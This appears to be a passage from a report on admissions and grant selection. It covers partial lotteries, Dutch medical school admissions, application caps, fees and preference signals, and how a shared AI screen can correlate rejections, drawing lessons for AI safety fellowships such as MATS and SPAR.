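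Programs can also use a weighted lottery to estimate how many applicants with low scores would have done well. If each of 100 low scorers has a 5% chance of admission, about five get in, and each represents 20 applicants. If two of the five do well, the best estimate is that 40 of the 100 would have. Five people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but programs could combine results from several cohorts.

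### Drawing lots only where scores overlap

The Swiss National Science Foundation, which began using lotteries in 2019, tries to limit the draw to real ties. It uses a statistical model to estimate a range for each proposal's quality, then sets a provisional funding line at the best estimate for the lowest-ranked proposal it can afford. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line and rejects those whose whole range is below it. Those whose range includes the line go into a draw, which officials hold in public.

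Goldberg and colleagues applied this rule to 353 Swiss proposals from 2020. Their percentages imply that it would fund about 99 outright and choose seven more by lottery from a group of 13. The size of the lottery depends heavily on how the funder calculates the ranges. When the researchers used a method that let every missing review take any possible score, about 95 of the same proposals entered the lottery.

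They proposed MERIT, which compares applicants only by whether their ranges overlap. If one applicant's whole range is above another's, the first is better. If the ranges overlap, either could be better. MERIT sets each applicant's chance of admission so that the expected result is as good as possible under the least favorable ranking consistent with these comparisons.

The table shows a small case with invented scores that follows the pattern of one of their examples.

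| Applicant | Lowest and highest score | Chance if there is one place | Chance if there are two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7–9 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 5–8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 4–6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| D | 4–6 | 0 | 1/3 |

A is definitely better than C and D, so if the program has one place, only A or B could be the best choice. If the program always chose A, it might be wrong every time. A lottery that gives A and B equal chances guarantees that the program picks the better one half the time, whichever that is.

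If the program has two places, A must be in the top two, because only B could be better. The other top applicant could be B, C or D, so A gets a place and the other three enter a lottery for the second. On average, the program then admits at least 1.33 of the two best applicants. If it always chose A and B, it might admit only one of the two best.

Adding a second place reduces B's chance from a half to a third, which would be hard to explain to B. Goldberg and colleagues proved that no method with MERIT's guarantee can always avoid this. The same problem occurs under the Swiss rule. In the 2020 data, increasing the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%.

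MERIT also doesn't use the fact that B's range is mostly higher than those of C and D, which makes B probably the second-best applicant. A program that wants the best cohort on average should therefore admit A and B. MERIT suits a program that doesn't trust its scores enough to say how likely each ranking is and wants to guard against the worst case.

In simulations based on the Swiss model, MERIT selected about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss rule did. A ranking that adjusted for each reviewer's strictness did equally well without a draw, while ranking by unadjusted averages did much worse, so the benefit came from the adjustment. That benefit may be smaller in practice, because the simulations made differences in strictness the main source of error, but these differences accounted for very little of the disagreement among Norwegian grant reviewers.

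*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a weighted lottery, the Clipped Linear Lottery, for funders concerned that one reviewer's score can decide an application. The lottery limits how much any single score can change an applicant's chance of selection. The paper recommends MERIT for funders who mainly want the lottery to reflect uncertainty about which proposals are better.

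### What happened when funders tried it

New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding its Explorer Grants by lottery in 2013. Barnett (2016) wrote in *Funding by Lottery* that it was still the only agency bold enough to do so, probably because agency staff and politicians found lotteries unpalatable. Others have since followed, including the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and Science Foundation Ireland. They use the simplest kind of partial lottery, which gives everyone above the bar the same chance, so a proposal can lose to a clearly worse one.

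*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of the New Zealand applicants, the first researchers to have experienced such a lottery. Goldberg and colleagues cite this survey and another as evidence that most scientists with doctorates support some randomization in grant funding.

The British Academy introduced a partial lottery in 2022 for its Small Research Grants, which pay up to £10,000 for projects in the humanities and social sciences. Expert reviewers still decide which applicants qualify for the draw. The Academy wanted to reduce the work for assessors and applicants, and thought a draw would be less open to unconscious bias. In 2024, it extended the trial to seed funding for early-career researchers.

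The Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that award-holders were becoming more diverse in ethnicity and institution. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that, by January 2025, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. The Academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants found the result easier to accept.

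The total number of applicants rose too, with a larger proportional rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. If more people from a group apply, more of them will win even if reviewers are as biased as before, so the figures don't show that the draw made decisions fairer. The draw may instead have persuaded more people to apply who had expected reviewers to reject them. That is a benefit, but the miss rate goes up if the number of qualified applicants rises faster than the number of grants.

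One German funder held its draw before the review, so reviewers read only the applications that were drawn, and the funder could decide in advance how many reviews it would need. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports a higher share of women and lower estimated costs with this method, which both applicants and reviewers accepted. The study was observational, so something other than the draw may have increased the share of women.

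It could make sense for an overloaded program to discard some applications at random without reading them. In the ranking model, a program does equally well if it reads 2,000 applications hurriedly, with a validity of 0.43, or draws 1,000 of them at random and reads those carefully enough to reach 0.50. Drawing first would be better if the extra time raised validity above 0.50.

### Dutch medical schools

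The Netherlands introduced a national weighted lottery for medical school in 1972. Everyone in it had the required school diploma, but applicants with outstanding grades were three times as likely to get in as those who had barely passed. Ten Cate reports in *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees* (2021) that about a third of applicants got in, and that those who lost could try twice more.

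In 1996, an outstanding school graduate who had lost three times appealed, and there was a public outcry. Cases like this are bound to happen in a large lottery, because even with a two-thirds chance of winning each year, one applicant in 27 loses three times in a row. The government later guaranteed places to students with an average grade of at least 8 out of 10, and from 2000 it let medical schools select some students themselves. In 2017, it abolished the lottery.

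When selection and the lottery were both in use, applicants whom a school rejected in its selection automatically entered the lottery, and some won. Researchers could therefore compare how rejected and selected applicants performed in the same courses. *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* (Vos, Wouters and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for 1,050 students who started at a medical school in Amsterdam between 2006 and 2009. The school had first scored applicants on motivation and extracurricular activities, then tested the highest scorers on material they had just studied.

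| Group | Students | Degree in three years | Degree in four years | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 416 | 64% | 81% | 7% |
| Rejected after the tests | 57 | 51% | 79% | 4% |
| Rejected before the tests | 169 | 57% | 80% | 8% |
| Withdrew from selection | 42 | 43% | 71% | 17% |
| Entered only the lottery | 366 | 52% | 74% | 9% |

All groups except the first got in by lottery. About 80% of the rejected students earned the three-year degree within four years, almost the same share as among the selected students. If earning the degree within four years is the standard, most of the school's rejections were false negatives.

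Vos and colleagues found no significant difference between selected students and either rejected group, but the rejected groups were small. When those groups are combined, 56% of rejected students finished in three years, compared with 64% of selected students, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Selection may have identified faster students without much increasing the share who would eventually finish.

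A medical school in Rotterdam had better results with the same two-step procedure. *Selection of medical students* (Urlings-Strop, Stijnen and colleagues) compared 389 selected students with 938 lottery students who started between 2001 and 2004. Lottery students were 2.6 times as likely to drop out, according to *Lessons learned from 15 years of non-grades-based selection for medical school* (Stegers-Jager, 2017), and selected students later got better grades in their first hospital placements. Part of the dropout difference may come from who chose to take part in selection, since another Rotterdam study found that participants dropped out less often than people who entered only the lottery.

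Wouters, Croiset and colleagues (2018), in *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions*, reviewed these and other comparisons and found mostly small or inconsistent differences. They also reported a Taylor-Russell calculation, assuming that schools admit around 60% of applicants, in which selection raised the share of successful students from 81.3% to 83.1%, or about six more students at each school. If schools admit a third of applicants, the gain is about three percentage points, or ten students.

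That result depends on a high base rate, since nearly everyone eligible for Dutch medical school can finish the course. The figures imply that selection had a validity of only about 0.10. If 20% of a fellowship's applicants were qualified and it admitted 5%, selection this weak would still raise the share of qualified fellows from 20% under a lottery to about 26%. The Dutch results are therefore more relevant to choosing among people who have already passed a demanding screen than to choosing from a fellowship's whole applicant pool.

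Policy changed again partly because selection had become less equal without clearly producing better doctors. *Selection tools and student diversity in health professions education* reports that a national study found applicants' chances became more unequal after the lottery ended. Women, applicants from the ethnic majority and those from richer families were more likely to get in. Parliament voted in 2020 to allow lotteries again, and the law took effect in 2023.

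The medical school in Groningen returned to an unweighted lottery in 2025. Its vice dean told Erasmus Magazine, in *Indirect discrimination?*, that its students had been growing more alike and that many came from families who could afford preparation courses for the selection tests. Two more of the eight Dutch medical schools now use a full lottery, and Utrecht admits 238 students by lottery and 59 by selection. The other four still use selection for every place.

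A lottery can't make admitted students representative if the applicants aren't. *Inequality of opportunity in selection procedures limits diversity in higher education* points out that most applicants to selective Dutch university programs come from better-off families without an underrepresented migration background, so most lottery winners would too.

### Fairness, effort and extra applications

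The Dutch appeal in 1996 shows how a lottery can lose public support. People will accept that a good applicant was unlucky once, but a system that repeatedly rejects an obviously excellent one is harder to defend. Applicants also like to feel that their effort counts. In *Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education*, a Dutch study that tried to find common ground on admissions, ten stakeholders preferred a lottery, ten preferred selection and none wanted a combination. Twelve of the experts did want a combination, and they favored admitting the top group, rejecting the bottom group and drawing lots in the middle, which would have protected the student in the 1996 case.

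Losing a draw may hurt less than losing a competition. Erasmus Magazine interviewed a 17-year-old with high grades who was rejected because of a low score on a personality test. She wondered for a long time what was wrong with her, and got in a year later without any training. A fellowship that rejects applicants by lot can truthfully tell them they were good enough, which might keep some of them in the field.

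A draw also changes how much work applicants do, because someone who is sure to pass the bar gains nothing by improving their application further. This is useful if they would only have polished the wording, but harmful if they would have learned something, such as how to run a small experiment. A program can keep the incentive by putting a demanding work test before the draw.

Lower effort may also attract more applicants, including weaker ones. In the partial lottery example, someone ranked 180th out of 2,000 has a 50% chance, but none if the program takes the top 100. More people like that will apply, and if the number who pass the bar rises from 200 to 300, each one's chance falls from 50% to 33%. The best applicants, who are the most likely to have other offers, may not wait for the result.

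The Amsterdam results show some evidence of this sorting. Students who had entered only the lottery took longer to finish than those who had tried for selection, and Vos and colleagues suggest that a demanding procedure discouraged weaker applicants when an easier route was available. But such a procedure can also discourage people who underestimate their chances, and Wouters and colleagues say that applicants from less traditional backgrounds do so more often.

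### How a fellowship could use a draw

MATS, Pivotal and SPAR describe admissions processes in which people make the final choices, without a random draw. The student group at Yale came closer to a lottery when it began treating everyone above a basic standard alike, but applicants it had no room for only had to wait for a later round.

A lottery used only to break ties would fit a mentored fellowship best. Mentors want particular skills, and few would accept a fellow drawn at random from everyone who passed a general test. But a mentor with two places might have one clear favorite and four other applicants who seem equally good. The mentor could take the favorite and let the program draw the second fellow from the other four. If the mentor has no way to rank those four, the draw doesn't lower the cohort's expected quality.

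The program would also get a comparison group at almost no expense. Mentors ranked 189 MATS applicants in summer 2026. If they marked even a third of a similar number as tied, and about half of the tied applicants won places, each cohort would add roughly 30 people to each side of the comparison. After three or four cohorts, MATS could start to see how much a place changes what people go on to do.

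## Application limits and repeat attempts

Work tests, references and lotteries help a program choose among the applications it receives. A program can also try to reduce the number of applications by capping them, charging for them or asking applicants which places they want most. Reviewers would then have more time for each application, but some of the people who didn't apply might have done well.

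### Why people apply too widely

If ten fellowships have ten places each and 1,000 people each apply to two of them, every program gets 200 applications. With 100 hours of reading time, a program can spend 30 minutes on each. Someone who applies to four programs instead of two nearly doubles their chance of getting in somewhere. But if everyone does this, every program gets 400 applications and has 15 minutes for each. There are still only 100 places, so the average applicant does twice the work for the same 10% chance and a less careful reading.

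Economists call this *congestion*. Applicants consider their own chances but not the reading time they use up or the places they take from others. Horton and Vasserman, in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, illustrate the problem with a simple model. If A people apply for a job, their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer hires the best of them, the expected quality of the new worker is

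A / (A + 1)

If applicants' quality is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected quality of the best of 50 applicants is 0.9804, and a 51st applicant raises it to 0.9808. The 51st applicant has a 2% chance of getting the job, which may be worth an hour's work, but almost all of that chance comes at the expense of the other 50.

### A cap on applicants

Horton and Vasserman tested an application cap in a large online market for remote work such as programming and data entry. Over four months, about 46,000 job posts entered the experiment, and a random half had a soft cap. The site hid a capped post from new applicants once it had 50 active applications or was five days old, but the employer could reopen it by clicking a button.

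Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024) report in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, a later version of the paper, that capped jobs received 11% fewer applicants. Most jobs lost only about two applicants. The large reductions were in the most popular tenth of jobs, which normally attracted about 40% of all applications.

Employers with capped posts were just as likely to hire someone as those without caps, and there was no clear change in wages, hours worked or feedback. Employers with capped posts hired fewer late applicants and more early ones. Reopening a post took only a click, but only about 7% of employers did it, so most apparently saw little value in more applications. Applications to capped jobs were about 17% more likely to succeed.

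A fellowship could lose more from a cap than these employers did. An employer who needs a competent programmer for a short job can probably find one among the first 50 applicants, but a fellowship may be looking for a few exceptional people.

A first-come cap also favors people who hear about the program early, and they are likely to be the ones with friends in the field. On the job site, applications most often arrived about half an hour after an employer posted the job. A fellowship that can't read every application would do better to keep its deadline and choose at random which ones to read.

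Programs could also show applicants how many people have already applied to each project. In *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*, Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026) ran experiments on a job board and found that displaying the number of earlier applicants steered people toward less crowded jobs and increased the total number of applications. This could help SPAR, where one project received 249 applications and another received five, but it wouldn't reduce the program's total workload. Applicants in the cap experiment could already see roughly how competitive each job was, and the popular jobs still filled up.

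### Application fees

A fee makes people consider whether applying is worthwhile. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* studied an online labor market that introduced one. Workers sent fewer applications, chose jobs that suited them better and put more effort into standing out, and employers found better matches. *Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets* (He and Magnac, 2022) tested several application costs experimentally in a real matching market and found that a low cost reduced congestion without making the matches worse.

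In the labor market study, however, the fee also made workers more cautious. They became more likely to apply for jobs that used familiar skills, and less likely to apply to employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. A similar reaction would hurt an alignment fellowship that hopes to attract physicists and mathematicians who have never worked on AI.

Even very small application fees can keep newcomers from finding work. In *Subsidizing Job Search Considered Harmful*, Filippas, Fradkin and Horton (2023) studied a site where each application cost one to six "coins", worth 15 cents each. New workers normally received 20 free coins, but in the experiment 753,609 new workers were randomly given 20, 40, 60 or 80. Those given 80 coins had $9 more in credit than those given 20, sent 47% more applications and were nearly 30% more likely to find work.

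Many newcomers stopped applying long before they ran out of coins. Filippas and colleagues think each rejection lowered people's estimate of their own chances until another application no longer seemed worthwhile. The fee discouraged some people who would have found work, but many more who would have applied without success. The researchers calculated that the time spent on the additional applications was worth more than the average benefit to workers.

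### Marking a few favorites

In the United States, new doctors apply for residencies, which are training posts in a medical specialty. By 2020, applicants in competitive surgical fields were each sending about 75 applications, so programs couldn't tell who really wanted to come. Many specialties have since introduced *preference signals*, which let each applicant mark a limited number of programs as favorites. An applicant can write to any number of programs calling each one their first choice, but the central application system enforces the limit on signals.

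The number of applications fell in several of these specialties. Kwan, Salib and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Otolaryngology Signaling Match Trends Between 2018‐2024 With Other Surgical Specialties*, used survey answers from people who had gotten a residency. Their average number of applications fell between the 2020–21 and 2023–24 seasons from 77 to 47 in orthopedic surgery, from 77 to about 50 in neurosurgery and from 75 to 49 in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat).

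Giving applicants only a few signals doesn't seem to reduce applications. In *A Review of Program Signaling Effects, Perceptions, and Trends for Medical Residencies*, Valadez, Liang and colleagues found that applications kept rising in urology, where applicants had five signals, didn't change in obstetrics and gynecology, where they had 18, and fell in orthopedic surgery, where they had 30. Urology later raised its number to 30. The average number of applications per urology applicant then fell from 67.5 in 2024 to 44.1 in 2026, according to Nwogu, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *The Society of Academic Urology*.

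Urology applicants still received about 14 interview offers each, and Nwogu and colleagues take this to suggest that signals made applying more efficient. Applicants did save effort, but programs decide how many people to interview, so the average would have stayed about the same even if the wrong people were getting the interviews.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Program Signaling & Interview Invitations Across Specialties* (2025), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), gives interview rates for applicants who did and didn't signal a program. The table uses the median program's rates for graduates of US MD schools.

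| Specialty | Signals per applicant | Interviewed, with a signal | Interviewed, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child neurology | 3 | 92% | 67% |
| Pediatrics | 5 | 87% | 52% |
| Pathology | 5 | 69% | 26% |
| Neurology | 8 | 67% | 22% |
| Neurosurgery | 25 | 39% | 2% |
| Otolaryngology | 25 | 43% | 1% |
| Orthopedic surgery | 30 | 26% | 0% |

The next season was similar, with rates of 26% and 0% in orthopedic surgery and 86% and 59% in pediatrics, according to AAMC (2026). These comparisons don't control for qualifications, and applicants probably signal programs where they expect to do well, so part of each gap would exist without signals.

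But a rate of 0% is hard to explain that way. Just over half of the orthopedic program directors in the studies Valadez and colleagues reviewed said they interviewed only people who had signaled. In orthopedic surgery, 30 signals therefore work much like a limit of 30 applications, and an excellent applicant who signals the wrong programs may get no interviews elsewhere. *Mentorship in a changing dermatology landscape* argues that this is most likely to happen to people who misjudge how competitive they are or have no mentor, though it gives no data.

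Signals also do little for applicants whom programs would not consider anyway. In 2025, the median pediatric program interviewed 26% of the foreign medical school graduates who signaled it and 6% of those who didn't. In orthopedic surgery and otolaryngology, the median rate for foreign graduates was 0% whether or not they signaled.

Signals don't always save readers' time either. *Inaugural year of preference signaling in im subspecialty fellowships* reports that directors of specialist medical fellowships didn't think they did. It also reports that a quarter of hematology and oncology programs reviewed only applications with a signal. Those programs presumably saved time by rejecting all other applications unread.

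Alignment fellowships could use signals of preference only if they shared a system for counting them. Otherwise, applicants could tell MATS, Pivotal and Anthropic that each was their favorite. A single program could limit signals more easily. SPAR, for example, might let people apply to any number of projects but mark only three as favorites. Mentors could use the marks to choose between similar applicants and still read the unmarked applications.

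### A yearly limit per researcher

The NIH now considers at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2025) that some investigators had been submitting many applications, possibly with the help of AI, and that this could unfairly strain reviewers. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* says the year used for the limit depends on when NIH's advisory councils meet as well as when researchers submit.

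Total applications have continued to rise. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications for the January 2027 council round, with the small-business deadlines still to come. The previous record was 33,640, for May 2026. Applications might have risen even more without the limit, so the increase doesn't show that it failed. But a limit on each person can do little about growth that comes from more people applying, and NIH had already acknowledged that only a small percentage of applications came from people who averaged more than six a year.

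NIH has responded to the volume of applications by discussing a smaller share of them. Most review panels used to discuss about half of their applications and will now discuss 30% to 35%. Applications in the middle third get three written reviews but no discussion, and NIH can still fund them. If discussion corrects some reviewers' mistakes, the applications that are no longer discussed are more likely to be rejected by mistake.

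### People who never apply

The miss rate leaves out good researchers who never apply, so losing them can make it look better.

The program in earlier examples has 2,000 applicants, 100 places and a validity of 0.50. The table shows what might happen if a fee or limit discouraged some of those applicants. Readers are no more accurate than before, and who stays away is random within each group.

| Who stays away | Qualified applicants | Qualified fellows | Recorded miss rate | Miss rate including people who stayed away |
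|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 58 | 85% | 85% |
| Half of the unqualified, a quarter of the qualified | 300 | 64 | 79% | 84% |
| Half of each group | 200 | 51 | 74% | 87% |
| A quarter of the unqualified, half of the qualified | 200 | 44 | 78% | 89% |

The recorded miss rate falls in every case, including the last, where the program loses about a quarter of its qualified fellows. Staff who judged a fee by the program's own records would therefore conclude that the fee had worked, regardless of which applicants it deterred.

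The labor market studies suggest that newcomers and people considering unfamiliar work are among those who stop. The studies covered short jobs rather than research, and they didn't measure how good those people would have been. A fellowship could learn more from unfinished applications. Roughly 800 people seem to have started a MATS application in summer 2025 without completing it. If MATS sent a random half of such people an encouraging email and gave them an extra week, it could see how many came back and whether mentors ranked them.

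### Trying more than once

Limits also take away second chances. If a program accepts a good applicant with probability p, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance that m attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^m

With p = 0.3, the chance that a good applicant fails every attempt is 70% for one attempt, 49% for two and 24% for four. The formula gives the same result whether the applicant tries four programs in one year or one program four times.

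Real decisions aren't independent, partly because some good applicants are easier to recognize than others. Half of the good applicants might have a 50% chance of acceptance each time, and the other half, perhaps people from unusual backgrounds, only 10%. The average is still 30%, but more of the second group will be rejected repeatedly.

Programs may also reject the same good applicants because they share a source of error, such as the same AI model used with similar instructions. The third row below assumes that a shared screen passes 60% of good applicants and that each program's readers then independently accept half of those.

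| Chance that a good applicant fails every time | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 70% | 49% | 24% |
| Some good applicants are harder to recognize | 70% | 53% | 36% |
| Programs share an AI screen | 70% | 55% | 44% |
| Every program makes the same decision | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With the shared screen, more attempts cannot bring the figure below 40%. MATS streams had this problem in summer 2026, because most Empirical applicants had to pass one composite cutoff before any stream would read their applications. Applying to more streams didn't help those who failed it.

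The formula also leaves out people who give up. If half of the rejected applicants quit after each failure, the chance of never getting in over four possible attempts rises from 24% to 55%, even with independent decisions. Trying again can correct an error miss, but it doesn't add places, so for capacity misses it mostly changes who gets in. If 1,000 qualified people all apply to four programs with 100 places each, at least 600 will miss out.

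### When a better screen makes things worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lead to worse choices overall even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

Two programs have one place each, and three people, one of them outstanding, apply to both. A human reader ranks the outstanding applicant first half the time, and an AI model does so 60% of the time. When either ranks someone else first, the outstanding applicant is equally likely to come second or third. The programs choose one after the other, in random order.

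If each program has its own reader, the program that chooses first takes the outstanding applicant half the time. When it doesn't, the other program does so 62.5% of the time, because its reader makes different mistakes. Overall, the outstanding applicant gets a place 81% of the time.

If both programs use the AI, the second program takes the next name on the same list. The outstanding applicant gets in only if the AI ranks them first or second, which happens 80% of the time. The AI therefore misses them 20% of the time, slightly more often than the less accurate method does.

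Neither program has a reason to go back to human readers, though. Switching from a reader to the AI raises a program's chance of getting the outstanding applicant from 41% to 48% if the other program uses a reader, and from 38% to 40% if the other uses the AI. Both will therefore choose the AI and have a 40% chance, slightly lower than the 41% they would have if both used readers.

The difference in this example is small, and a much more accurate AI would be better for everyone. But the example shows why a program can't judge a screen only by how well it works on its own. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) connects the problem to congestion, since employers with the same ranking compete for the same people, and finds that making the level of competition known helps. Fellowships could also deliberately use different models and criteria, or have people read a random sample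 of the applications their AI rejects.

### Returning applicants at MATS

MATS found that people who had applied before did better than first-time applicants. Most of their advantage was in the early stages, and the gap was much smaller among applicants who reached mentors.

Returning applicants may do better because they have become better researchers since their last attempt, or have learned how to present their experience. Or the stronger rejected applicants may have been more likely to reapply, in which case returning applicants would do better even if nobody had improved. MATS says it can't separate this self-selection from real improvement without tracking when people applied before and how far they got.

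The smaller gap at the mentor stage also doesn't show what caused the original difference. The early stages remove weak applicants from both groups, so the remaining applicants should be more alike whatever the cause.

Comparing each person's old and new scores would help, but it could overstate improvement. Some people were rejected partly because their application happened to get a harsh reading, and they would tend to score higher the next time without having changed. A better test would be to invite a random half of the near misses to reapply and compare how many from each half eventually get in and do well. This would show whether encouragement recovers good applicants who would otherwise have given up. That matters because the NIH study of narrowly rejected applicants found that a rejection can cause people to leave permanently.
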